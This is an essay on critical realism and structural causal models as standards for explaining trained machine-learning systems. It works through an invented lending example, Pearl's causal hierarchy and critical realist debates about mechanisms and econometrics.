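# Critical realism and the causal explanation of learned systems

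## What would it mean for an explanation of a learned system to track causal structure?

Critical realism, a position in the philosophy of science, holds that to explain an event is to identify the real mechanisms that produced it, and that such mechanisms exist whether or not anyone observes their effects. Applied to machine learning, this means that an explanation of a trained model should track the causal structure underlying the model's behaviour. That structure includes both the causes in the world that produced the model's data and the causes in the model that turn an input into an output. An explanation can be right about one set of causes and wrong about the other.

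### Trained models and their explanations

A learned system, or trained model, is a function whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to data. A programmer chooses the form of the function and a measure of error, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters until the error on past examples is small. A credit-scoring model may have a handful of parameters, while a neural network, which passes its input through successive layers of simple arithmetic, may have billions, and nobody chose any of their values for a reason.

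*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) traces the interest in explanation back to expert systems such as MYCIN, which applied explicit rules to help doctors select antimicrobial drugs. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask for the reasoning behind it. Most learned systems contain no such rules, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) developed to provide a substitute.

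Some of the demand for explanations comes from people affected by decisions. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2025 that the explanation in such a case must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. A rejected loan applicant may also want to know how to get the loan in future, which *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) treats as a separate question from why the lender refused.

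According to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), people usually use "AI explanation" to mean some information about what influences a model's decision. Methods differ a good deal in the information they produce.

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output for one input among that input's features, giving each a number. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near that input. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players according to their contributions. A customer might learn from either method that low savings took twelve points off a credit score.

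A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In a typical example from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a credit score 50 points higher would have met the approval threshold. One can find such a change just by running the model on altered inputs.

In *circuit analysis*, researchers search a neural network for a small set of connected components that carries out a particular task. They then disable those components and check whether the behaviour changes. The analysis produces a kind of wiring diagram with a description of what each part does. A successful test is good evidence that the circuit affects behaviour on the inputs tested, but as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, it does not yet establish that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

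### A lender as a structural causal model

"Influence" is a causal word, and the standard way of making it exact is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, an SCM has four parts: the variables of interest, a set of background variables standing for everything outside the model, one equation for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each equation has the form

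v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the direct causes of v (its "parents") and u for the background factors that also bear on it. The arrow matters. The right-hand side produces the left, and not the other way round.

Take an invented lender whose applicants differ in income I, savings S and the amount they repay, Y. All three are distances from the average applicant, so a negative value is merely below average. The world works like this:

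- I ← U₁
- S ← I + U₂
- Y ← 2I + U₃

The three background terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. People with higher incomes save more and repay more, and the U terms, which represent luck and temperament, account for the remaining variation.

A causal graph shows the same model without the arithmetic, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, one arrow runs from income to savings and another from income to repayment. The lack of an arrow from savings to repayment is itself a claim that, with income held fixed, savings make no difference to what anyone repays.

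Structural equations define what would happen if someone removed or replaced one of them, whereas an ordinary statistical regression, which can look the same on paper, only describes the population as it is (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, in *Causal Inference*). An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. It is a substantial assumption that the other mechanisms in a real system would also stay as they were.

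The lender trains a model on records of savings and repayments but has no records of income. The model is a straight line through the origin, f(S) = wS, with w chosen to minimise the average squared error. The best w is the covariance of S and Y divided by the variance of S, which is 2/2 = 1, so the model's score is f(S) = S. No other function of savings alone would predict repayment with a smaller average squared error.

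### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called his ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. For the lender's applicants, the answer is different at each level.

At the level of association, the question is how much repayment to expect from applicants who turn out to have savings of 1. Income and luck contribute equally to the spread in savings, so on average half of the excess is due to income. The average income in this group is therefore 0.5, and the expected repayment is E[Y | S = 1] = 1, which is also the model's score.

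At the level of intervention, suppose someone adds or withdraws money until every applicant's account holds 1. This replaces the equation for savings with S = 1. Incomes do not change and still average 0, so E[Y | do(S = 1)] = 0. Savings have no effect on repayment, although they predict it.

A gap of this sort can even reverse the direction of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% would survive if no one were. This is because the drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the others, and doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop in this population.

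Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a single case. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) sets out Pearl's three steps for answering them. One infers the background factors from what actually happened (abduction), changes the equation in question (action), and computes the result with the same background factors (prediction). For an applicant with I = 1, S = 2 and Y = 2.5, U₂ must be 1, since savings exceed income by 1, and U₃ must be 0.5. Had this person's savings been 3, repayment would still have been 2(1) + 0.5 = 2.5. Had income been 2, savings would have been 3 and repayment 4.5. This repayment is above the population average of 4 under do(I = 2) because the applicant repays 0.5 more than income alone would suggest.

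Wang and colleagues borrow an example to show the difference between the two upper levels. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Guessing heads is as good a policy as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, in a precise mathematical sense, data from a lower level do not settle questions at the higher levels. Answering those questions from lower-level data requires further assumptions.

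A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated assumptions together fix its value. If they don't, we are left with an *equivalence class*, the set of models that fit the evidence equally well. The lender's records contain only S and Y, and they would be the same in a world where savings do cause repayment through the equation Y ← S + noise, with noise of variance 3. Under do(S = 1), the expected repayment is 0 in the lender's world and 1 in the alternative, and no number of further records of the same kind would distinguish the two. If the lender also recorded income, and could assume that savings and repayment have no other common cause, the effect would be identifiable, because the lender could compare applicants with the same income and find that savings make no difference.

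### Two causal structures

The lender example contains two systems, each with its own causes. In the data-generating process, meaning the causes in the world that produced the records, income affects both savings and repayment. In the trained model, only savings affect the score. The table compares what happens to the score with what happens to repayment.

| Case | Score | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
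| Applicants observed with S = 1 (average) | 1 | 1 |
| All applicants under do(S = 1) (average) | 1 | 0 |
| The applicant with I = 1, S = 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The same applicant, had savings been 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The same applicant, had income been 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

An explanation *tracks* a causal structure if the dependences it describes hold in the system it is meant to explain. Suppose the lender approves scores of 3 or more and tells our applicant, "With savings of 3 you would have been accepted." This is true of the trained model, as anyone can check by running it. But it is wrong as advice on becoming a better borrower, because moving in money from a relative's account would raise the score without changing repayment. An explanation that cites income has the opposite problem. Income does affect repayment, but it is not an input to the model and affects the score only through savings.

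König and colleagues distinguish *acceptance*, a change in the model's prediction, from *improvement*, a change in the real-world state that the model predicts. Their example is a system that screens hospital visitors for Covid partly by symptoms. Cough drops may change the prediction, but they do not cure the infection. In lending, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores without becoming any more able to repay.

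The trained model in the example is simple, since its whole causal structure is one line of arithmetic. A large neural network also has a causal structure in this sense. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) treats the network's layers and outputs as the variables of an SCM and the particular input as a background factor. The same ladder applies to the inside of the network. Joshi and colleagues work through the case of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Researchers may find that the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute) predict refusal, which is an association. They may overwrite the activations and see refusals become more frequent, which is an intervention. They may also ask whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it in fact complied with, which is a counterfactual question. The obstacle here is scale more than access, because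 researchers can usually intervene on a network they hold far more freely than on a population of borrowers.

### The thesis and what it leaves open

The general thesis is that an explanation of a learned system should track underlying causal structure, and that causal models do this through stated assumptions about how things in reality are related. One source is a short passage by Mattioli and colleagues, who sort XAI methods by their philosophical assumptions and classify causal models under critical realism. Causal models, they write, "make relational assumptions about reality", and those assumptions also serve to explain the models. In the lender's case, the assumptions would be the two arrows and the absence of the third. Karimi goes much further, arguing that the long disagreement over what makes an explanation correct persists because researchers have neglected an existing standard,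 the causal model governing "the relevant system".

The thesis first raises the question of whether explanations should track causal structure at all. If they should, there is still a dispute over whether the relevant structure is that of the world or that of the trained model. The choice leads to different answers for the rejected applicant.

Mattioli and colleagues themselves say that causal models perform markedly worse than others and apply less widely, because of strong assumptions and limits on what is tractable. The lender, for example, would lose accuracy if it dropped savings from its model because savings do not cause repayment. It would have no inputs left, and its average squared error would rise from 3 to 5.

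The remaining question is whether anyone can recover either structure from a learned system. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that we ordinarily presume causal mechanisms exist whether or not we can discover them in practice, a presumption that a critical realist would share. Joshi and colleagues stress that identifiability concerns what evidence can recover, not what exists. Both can be right, because a mechanism may be real even when the available evidence fits several others equally well.

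## What does critical realism claim about causes?

Critical realism rests mainly on the work of the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar (1944–2014). He developed a theory of causal laws for the natural sciences in *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975) and adapted it to the study of society in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979). Readers influenced by Bhaskar coined the name "critical realism", and he later adopted it (Kaidesoja 2009, *Studies on Ontological and Methodological Foundations of Critical Realism*). Other philosophers, including Roy Wood Sellars and C. D. Broad, have used the same name for their own positions.

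### Mechanisms, events and experiences

Bhaskar argued against a view of causal laws that goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. According to Hume, we never observe one thing making another happen. We only observe that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. In his view, a causal law is such a regularity, or "constant conjunction". The glossary of The Web Site for Critical Realism calls the reduction of causal laws to patterns of events *actualism*.

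Bhaskar thought actualists leave out a layer of reality. He distinguished three domains, each of which includes the one before. The *empirical* consists of what people experience. The *actual* consists of everything that happens, whether or not anyone experiences it. The *real* also includes the things and structures that make events happen, and their powers, even when those powers have no effect. If a leaf falls in an empty forest, the fall is actual but not empirical. Before the leaf fell, its susceptibility to gravity was already real.

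Bhaskar used the term *generative mechanism* for what produces events, and defined it as "nothing other than a way of acting of a thing". Critical realists apply the term to animal instincts and market economies as well as to atoms. A mechanism in this sense is a causal power, something a thing can do even when it isn't doing it. Bhaskar used the word *tendency* to allow for cases where a power is at work but fails to produce its usual result because something else interferes.

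McWherter (2012), in *Reconstructing Bhaskar's Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity*, illustrates the difference between exercising a tendency and fulfilling it with Galileo's law of fall, according to which bodies of any weight fall with the same uniform acceleration. A metal ball on one of Galileo's inclined planes exercises this tendency and fulfils it. An autumn leaf exercises it without fulfilling it, because air resistance and wind disturb its fall. A kleptomaniac has a tendency to steal even when not stealing anything, and exercises it without fulfilling it when arrested for attempted shoplifting.

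A system is *closed* when nothing interferes with the mechanism of interest, so that the same effect regularly follows the same cause. Otherwise it is *open*. A well-shielded laboratory circuit is nearly closed, whereas the weather and the economy are open.

Bhaskar combined this realism about mechanisms with modesty about knowledge. He called theories *transitive*, because people make and revise them, and he called the things they describe *intransitive*, because those things don't depend on our theories. Metals conducted electricity before anyone had a theory of conduction, and would still do so if there were no physicists. Critical realists therefore accept that any theory may be wrong, but they still think some theories are better than others, because there is something for a theory to get right.

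### The argument from experiment

Bhaskar's best-known argument for mechanisms begins with what scientists do in laboratories. He presented it piecemeal, and McWherter reconstructs it from four premises:

1. Experiments are a significant and intelligible part of natural science.
2. Scientists bring about the sequences of events that they observe in experiments.
3. Those sequences are regular, or at least can be.
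4. The regularities somehow give scientists access to causal laws, whatever laws turn out to be.

A follower of Hume could accept all of these. Bhaskar then asks what the world must be like for experiments to make sense.

Regular sequences of events must be fairly uncommon outside the laboratory. If event B always followed event A in ordinary life, scientists could just watch, and would have no reason to build apparatus to make B follow A. Most of the world is therefore an open system.

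Causal laws also cannot be regular sequences of events. Someone who wires up a circuit to test Ohm's law produces a regular relation between voltage and current. If the law were that relation, the experimenter would have created it rather than discovered it, and interference from a stray magnetic field could abolish it. There would also be hardly any laws outside the laboratory, where sequences are irregular. For example, leaves drifting to the ground would refute Galileo's law of falling bodies.

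Bhaskar argued that causal laws describe the tendencies of mechanisms, which stay the same inside and outside the laboratory. Experiments are worth doing only if their results apply elsewhere, so the laboratory and the world outside must have something in common. He saw mechanisms as the only candidate, since regularities are mostly missing outside the laboratory and anyone can observe that some events follow others without doing an experiment. In the laboratory a mechanism acts undisturbed and produces a regularity, while outside it acts alongside other mechanisms and the results vary. In an interview with Buch-Hansen (2005), Bhaskar said that to call something a causal law is to assume "that it will operate outside the experimental setup".

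Philosophers call this a *transcendental* argument, a kind associated with Immanuel Kant. It starts from something that hardly anyone disputes and asks what makes it possible. Its form is "P only if Q; P; therefore Q", where P is the claim that experiments are intelligible and Q is the conclusion about open systems, laws and mechanisms. The deduction is trivial, as Bhaskar said, so the argument depends on whether Q is the only way to make sense of P.

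The charge that Hume's followers make scientists the creators of natural laws is weaker than it looks. They can treat Ohm's law as the conditional regularity that current is proportional to voltage whenever a conductor has a fixed resistance and nothing interferes. An experimenter who wires up a circuit adds an instance of that regularity but doesn't create the regularity itself. A clumsy assistant who disturbs the circuit doesn't produce an exception, because the regularity covers only cases where nothing interferes.

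But this reply does not explain why the law is still useful when something interferes. To work out how a leaf moves in the wind, a physicist assumes that gravity makes its usual contribution even though the air makes another, which is close to what Bhaskar means by a tendency. In mechanics, a follower of Hume can appeal to a wider regularity between the total force and the motion. This is much harder for borrowers, because nobody has a law covering everything that affects whether people repay.

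### Objections to the argument and to causal powers

In *Is Bhaskar's Realism Realistic?*, the philosopher of science Alan Chalmers regarded Bhaskar's account of laws as the best available but doubted that the case for it was as conclusive as claimed. Other critics have objected to the form of Bhaskar's argument.

McWherter reports Alex Callinicos's complaint that Bhaskar starts from a contestable interpretation of what scientists do. Describing an experiment as closing an otherwise open system arguably presupposes the distinction that the argument is meant to establish. The four premises above avoid this problem because they mention neither intervention in nature nor the use of results outside the laboratory, and the argument derives both. But the argument depends heavily on the word "intelligible", which has to mean that experiments are not redundant and that their significance extends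 beyond the laboratory. A determined sceptic could refuse to grant that much at the outset.

Kant's followers can agree that experiments presuppose an orderly world of experience and still ask where the order comes from. Duindam (2017) points out that the order might exist independently of us or be imposed by our own cognition. Bhaskar supposed that experiments would be superfluous if cognition imposed the order. McWherter adds that scientists have to discover mechanisms from experience, so we cannot equate the mechanisms with our concepts of them. This seems right about particular laws, such as Ohm's law, but a Kantian can hold that the mind supplies only the general principle that every event has a cause, and that we still need experiments to find out which causes there are. The realist reply therefore does not refute this more general Kantian position.

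In *Metaphilosophical Naturalism and Naturalized Transcendentalism*, McWherter (2015) sets out and then answers a dilemma that Kaidesoja raised for Bhaskar. Suppose Bhaskar wants to know the structure of reality a priori, meaning without justification from experience. Kant explained such knowledge by saying that the mind contributes the structure, which a realist cannot accept. If Bhaskar instead relies on facts about how science works, his conclusions are as fallible as those facts and lack the certainty that Kant required of a transcendental argument.

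McWherter replies that the first half of the dilemma assumes Kant's explanation is the only possible one. A priori knowledge could be explained equally well if the nature of reality is what makes experience possible. As for the second half, Bhaskar came to accept that transcendental arguments are fallible. Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, but the premises can still be challenged.

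Kaidesoja (2017), in *Reclaiming Naturalized Critical Realism*, responds that "transcendental condition" makes no sense in a philosophy that is continuous with the empirical sciences. He would drop the notion and study what successful research assumes about the world. He also believes in causal powers and mechanisms, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. With fallible premises, Bhaskar's argument becomes something like an inference to the best explanation, in which mechanisms explain better than the alternatives why laboratory results are useful elsewhere. This is less than Bhaskar originally wanted, but it is probably enough for the thesis about learned systems, which requires mechanisms to be real but not a proof that they must be.

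Hume argued that we never perceive a causal power, and McWherter agrees that a tendency has no size, colour or smell. Realists answer that scientists infer tendencies from their effects. A related objection is that powers explain nothing, as when someone says that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. But naming a power only begins an explanation, which must then identify the power's basis. The critical realist Andrew Collier called this basis a mechanism, meaning the aspect of a thing's structure that gives it a certain power, such as whatever in an oxygen atom enables it to combine with two hydrogen atoms.

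Kaidesoja finds Bhaskar's early use of "causal power" ambiguous and would attribute powers only to concrete entities. He thinks Bhaskar was wrong to treat social structures as abstract entities that have effects. On this view, an applicant's income has no power to bring about repayment, although the applicant and the employer do have powers. Kaidesoja also complains that leading critical realists have no plausible account of how simplified, idealised models represent mechanisms. A causal model that describes borrowers with just three variables needs such an account.

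### Explaining without predicting

Mechanisms are often hidden, so scientists have to reason back to them from events. Critical realists call this *retroduction*, which means asking what mechanism, if it existed, would have produced an event. From the lender's records, one might retroduce either that savings raise repayment or that income raises both, but the records are not enough to tell which is true. To find out, the lender would need a case in which the two mechanisms would have different effects, such as an experiment that adds money to some applicants' accounts at random.

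In a closed system, anyone who knows the law and the starting conditions can use them either to predict the result or to explain it afterwards. Bhaskar denied that this symmetry extends to open systems. Explaining why a leaf landed by the fence requires identifying the mechanisms that acted on it, such as gravity, air resistance and a gust from the west. Predicting where it would land would have required knowing in advance which mechanisms would act, how strongly, and that no others would affect it. A failed prediction therefore doesn't show that a supposed mechanism is unreal.

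If the supporters of a theory can attribute every failure to interference, nothing will count against the theory. To keep it testable, they have to say what interfered and find separate evidence that it did.

Open systems can still be predictable to some degree. The lender's applicants form an open system in Bhaskar's sense, since people with the same savings repay different amounts, but knowing their savings still improves the lender's predictions. Some critical realists now accept that regularities exist outside the laboratory and that policy-making requires some ability to predict.

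Learned systems often show the opposite asymmetry, giving us prediction without explanation. The lender's model relies on a regularity that depends on income, so it would stop working if savings no longer followed income. For a critical realist, then, a model's accuracy on past data is poor evidence that it has identified a mechanism.

A trained model is much closer to a closed system than the world that produced its data, since researchers can change one component while keeping the rest fixed. But they still have to ask Bhaskar's question of whether a mechanism they have isolated on test inputs also operates on the inputs the model receives in use.

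### The label in research on AI explanation

In their survey of AI explanation methods, Mattioli and colleagues include critical realism as one entry in a larger classification. They sort methods by two assumptions, one about whether explanations of a model's behaviour exist independently of people, and the other about how far people can know them. This gives four main groups, or "paradigms".

| Paradigm | Do explanations exist? | How can people know them? | Example |
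|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | Yes, independently of people | Completely, by analysing the model | Gradients |
| Contemporary realist | Yes, independently of people | Partly, from a particular standpoint | Grad-CAM |
| Interpretive | Only in human minds | By building them to fit human understanding | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation |
| Postmodern | Only as relations | By comparing inputs or models | Integrated Gradients |

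All four examples work backwards through a neural network to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to its output. The gradient method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Mattioli and colleagues call it positivist because the answer comes straight from the model. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, by contrast, is based on a stipulated definition of an explanation as a set of pixel scores that add up to roughly the output. The support offered for it was mostly that the resulting pictures looked sensible. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel relative to a reference image, which may be blank, so its explanation of an image always depends on that reference.

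A method's category depends on both what it computes and how its developers justify it. DeepLIFT, another method that compares an input with a reference, counts as postmodern if the choice of reference is arbitrary. The developers of SHAP combined DeepLIFT with their own method and took the references from the training data, and the result counts as contemporary realist.

Mattioli and colleagues place causal models under contemporary realism too, in a three-sentence entry headed "Critical Realism" that names no particular causal method. They write that these models make their assumptions about reality "through foundationalism", and that these assumptions make the models "self-explanatory". They later contrast causal models, which are supposed to describe the object itself, with networks designed to imitate human reasoning, which describe a task in human terms.

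The reference to foundationalism fits Bhaskar badly. Foundationalists hold that knowledge rests on basic beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Bhaskar thought that scientists may have to revise any of their theories, so he would have treated the arrows in a causal graph as hypotheses. "Self-explanatory" is misleading for the same reason. An arrow from savings to repayment makes it clear why the lender expects savings to matter, but the arrow could still be wrong. Even a correct graph of borrowers would not explain how a separately trained neural network computes its scores.

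Mattioli and colleagues also differ from Bhaskar over what is real. They define realism about AI explanations as the belief that propositions explaining the model's behaviour exist independently of the human mind, and they set aside the real-world objects that the data might represent. Bhaskar would have counted such propositions as part of human knowledge and reserved independent existence for the mechanisms. He could have agreed that no explanation exists until somebody gives one, while insisting that the mechanism already existed.

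The classification is still partly right, because causal modellers, like critical realists, distinguish causes from patterns in the data. They intend each structural equation to hold even when someone replaces another, much as Bhaskar's mechanisms keep their tendencies when the surrounding conditions change. They also accept that one thing may affect another without any visible correlation, because a second influence cancels the first. Philosophers disagree about whether the arrows in causal models represent mechanisms or only the dependences that mechanisms produce, but in either case the arrows represent more than patterns in the data.

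Using a causal model does not make someone a critical realist. An analyst who treats the model's arrows as a convenient device for predicting the results of interventions will do the same calculations as one who believes in generative mechanisms. The term "critical realist" therefore better describes one way of interpreting causal models than the models themselves.

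## What does a causal model assume about reality?

The riskiest part of drawing a causal graph is leaving arrows out. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, by any amount, while a missing arrow means that it doesn't. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any data. The lender's graph, S ← I → Y, is compatible only with data in which savings and repayment are unrelated among people with the same income. This graph could easily be wrong, because some borrowers who lose their jobs keep up their payments out of savings. If enough of them do, the graph needs an arrow from S to Y.

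An arrow is "direct" only relative to the variables in the graph. If the lender added a variable D for the money left after rent and bills, the arrow from income to repayment might become I → D → Y, although nothing about the borrowers had changed. A realist about causes can accept this, since both graphs can describe the same causal process at different levels of detail.

### From arrows to probabilities and interventions

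The *Markov condition* connects the graph with probabilities. It states that each variable is independent of everything except its own effects, direct or indirect, once we know its direct causes. For the lender's graph, this means that the joint probability splits into one factor for each variable:

P(i, s, y) = P(i) P(s | i) P(y | i)

The condition holds in any SCM that has no causal loops and whose background factors are independent. It can fail because of how the records were selected. Suppose half of all loan applicants have ample savings, half have a good reference from an employer, and the two are unrelated. If the lender keeps files only on people with at least one of these advantages, everyone in the files who lacks savings has a good reference, compared with half of those who have savings. The two are therefore correlated in the files, although neither affects the other and they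 have no common cause.

*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that no unmeasured factor is a common cause of two variables in the graph. It fails for the lender's original records, which omit income. Bareinboim and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. But if the person reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the chance of a difference of 0 is still 1/6, because the dice determine the difference and the reported sum doesn't affect it. Modellers who suspect a hidden common cause usually draw a two-headed arrow between the variables, which shows their suspicion but often leaves them unable to calculate an effect.

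*Causal faithfulness*, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. It fails when effects cancel. Suppose each extra unit of income directly adds one unit to repayment but also leads people to borrow one more unit, and each unit borrowed reduces repayment by one. Writing B for the amount borrowed, we have B ← I + U and Y ← I − B + U′, which gives Y = U′ − U. Repayment is therefore independent of income, even though income affects it in two ways. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would infer the graph I → B ← Y, in which repayment wrongly appears as a cause of borrowing.

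The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. For a given graph, the unfaithful distributions have measure zero, so parameters picked at random would have zero probability of producing one. Wang and colleagues point out that faithful distributions can still be as close as you like to unfaithful ones. If each unit borrowed reduced repayment by 0.99 instead of 1, the assumption would be true, but the lender would need tens of thousands of records to notice that income and repayment were related. When Wang and colleagues require dependences to exceed some minimum strength, a substantial share of the possible distributions can fail to meet the requirement. Some cancellations are also deliberate. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature however much fuel the boiler burns, so fuel use and room temperature appear unrelated.

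Critical realists have particular reason to distrust faithfulness, because they hold that one mechanism can mask another. But they can still use causal graphs, because the definition of a causal graph does not include faithfulness. Researchers need that assumption mainly when they try to infer an unknown graph from data.

That definition does include *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. To find the effect of setting savings to 1, we delete the factor P(s | i) from the product above and leave P(i) and P(y | i) alone. Modularity would fail if the lender topped up everyone's savings and borrowers concluded that it would also forgive their debts. They would then repay less at every level of income, so the intervention on savings would also change the equation for repayment. As another example, Wang and colleagues mention medical treatments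 that alter how patients behave or report their symptoms.

An intervention also has to be well defined. Savings of 1 might come from a gift, a relative's loan or a year of eating at home, and these could affect repayment differently. In that case do(S = 1) would not refer to a single change.

### Why data cannot supply the assumptions

Consider three variables in a row. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, the Markov condition gives the joint probability P(x)P(z | x)P(y | z). The rules of probability let us rewrite it without changing its value:

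P(x)P(z | x)P(y | z) = P(z)P(x | z)P(y | z) = P(y)P(z | y)P(x | z)

The middle version belongs to the graph X ← Z → Y and the last to X ← Z ← Y. All three graphs therefore imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply nothing else about the data. Graphs that imply the same independencies are *Markov equivalent*. In the graph X → Z ← Y, by contrast, X and Y are independent to begin with but generally become dependent given Z, much as savings and references did in the lender's selected files.

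| Graph | Are X and Y independent? | Are they independent given Z? | Can setting X change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| X ← Z → Y | Not in general | Yes | No |
| X ← Z ← Y | Not in general | Yes | No |
| X → Z ← Y | Yes | Not in general | No |

We can therefore sometimes use data to rule graphs out, but not to choose between the first three. The lender has this problem even after it starts recording income. Its records would look the same if savings raised income, perhaps by paying for training, through I ← S/2 + noise with variance 1/2. Setting everyone's savings to 1 would then raise average repayment to 1, whereas in the lender's actual world it leaves the average at 0. We can find the effect of savings by comparing people with the same income only if we already know that income affects savings and not the other way round. Assuming a particular form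 for the equations sometimes lets us work out the direction, but linear equations with normal noise, like the lender's, fit the data equally well both ways.

Bareinboim and colleagues' result about Pearl's ladder, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, generalises the point. Let Lᵢ(M) stand for everything that is true of model M at level i, counting up from association as level 1. In the notation of *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), level j *collapses* to a lower level i for the true model M* if, for every SCM M with the same observed variables,

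Lᵢ(M*) = Lᵢ(M) implies Lⱼ(M*) = Lⱼ(M)

Two levels collapse when every model that agrees with the true model on all the lower-level facts also agrees with it on the higher-level facts. According to the theorem, the set of SCMs for which any levels collapse has measure zero.

For levels 1 and 2 the result is even stronger, because collapse never happens. Whenever the variables in a model depend on one another, one can build a rival model that produces the same observations, but in which a single hidden cause produces all the variables and none affects any other. A lack of correlation doesn't rule out an effect either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters, because a quarter of the population would recover only with the treatment and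 never take it.

Experiments leave a similar gap one level up, at counterfactuals. Suppose half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a randomised trial survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without it in the second. The trial results would be the same in both cases. Experiments do settle the counterfactuals in some systems, such as a fully deterministic one in which Y copies X.

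Bareinboim and colleagues connect the theorem with a maxim of the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". The causal premises can come from time order, which rules out an effect of repayment on earlier borrowing, or from randomization, since a lottery for the top-ups would ensure that income did not influence who received one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes restrictions that researchers justify by expert knowledge from those they justify only on the grounds that they exclude a negligible part of the possible models. Researchers usually justify faithfulness in the second way. Geraldo Bastías (2024), in *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models*, says that researchers often choose assumptions for convenience, and recommends drawing the graph so that others can see the assumptions behind it.

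The theorem supports Mattioli and colleagues' remark that causal models make relational assumptions about reality, since a model without any could not be used to answer causal questions. It gives less support to critical realism, because it assumes that some structural causal model produced the data. Someone who doubts that society contains anything like structural equations can accept the proof without accepting this assumption.

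### Do the equations describe mechanisms or only events?

Some critical realists do reject it. In *Economics and Reality* (1997), the economist Tony Lawson applied Bhaskar's ideas to econometrics, which fits statistical models to economic data. According to Bache's summary in *Critical Realism and Econometrics* (2003), the argument is that econometrics relies on strict regularities between observable events, which are rare in the social world.

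In *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*, Fleetwood defines a closed system by its output, as any part of the world in which event y regularly follows event x. Adding a random error to an equation doesn't make the system open, because "whenever x, then on average y" is still a regularity. By this definition, the lender's applicants form a closed system as long as average repayment keeps rising with savings, even though many other things influence each applicant.

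Fleetwood thinks most social patterns are looser than this. When wages rise, people sometimes offer to work more hours and sometimes do not. Lawson calls such patterns *demi-regs*. They are useful clues to a mechanism, but Fleetwood denies that a probability distribution describes them, because society contains nothing like a die that would generate one. An economist who writes hours worked as a function of the wage has therefore described a pattern of events, and probably one that doesn't exist. Fleetwood imagines a researcher whose model fits the data for 2005 to 2010 but goes wrong when she includes the years up to 2014. She adds another variable and the model fits again. In his view, she has described two different systems and has no grounds for expecting the new pattern to last.

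Other writers make the same criticism of causal modelling in general. Mingers and Standing, in *Why things happen*, class both structural equation modelling and regression as positivist methods that reduce causation to the regular succession of events. The blog post *Causal diagrams and causal mechanisms* calls the resemblance between causal graphs and diagrams of mechanisms "only skin-deep". One of its examples is a diagram of how drought can lead to depression and anxiety. Researchers would check such a diagram one mechanism at a time rather than fit the whole diagram to a dataset.

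Critical realists disagree about this. Singleton, Porter and colleagues (2023) argue that randomised trials can be part of critical realist research, and explore whether a form of structural equation modelling could take the analysis of a virtual-reality teaching trial beyond correlation. Martin-Schreiber and Navarrete (2024), in *A methodology to build causal models within critical realism*, propose using Pearl's structural causal models to study which mechanisms lead clinicians to diagnose borderline personality disorder. Their slogan is "DAG now, input the data later" (a DAG is a causal graph without loops). They like that a graph records how a theory changes, which suits Bhaskar's view that people make and revise their theories.

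The best answer to Lawson and Fleetwood comes from econometrics itself and predates their work. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked readers to imagine testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The results might be accurate enough to drive by, but they would not explain how the engine works, and they could become useless as soon as any part of it changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*. An autonomous relation describes part of the inner mechanism and continues to hold when other parts change.

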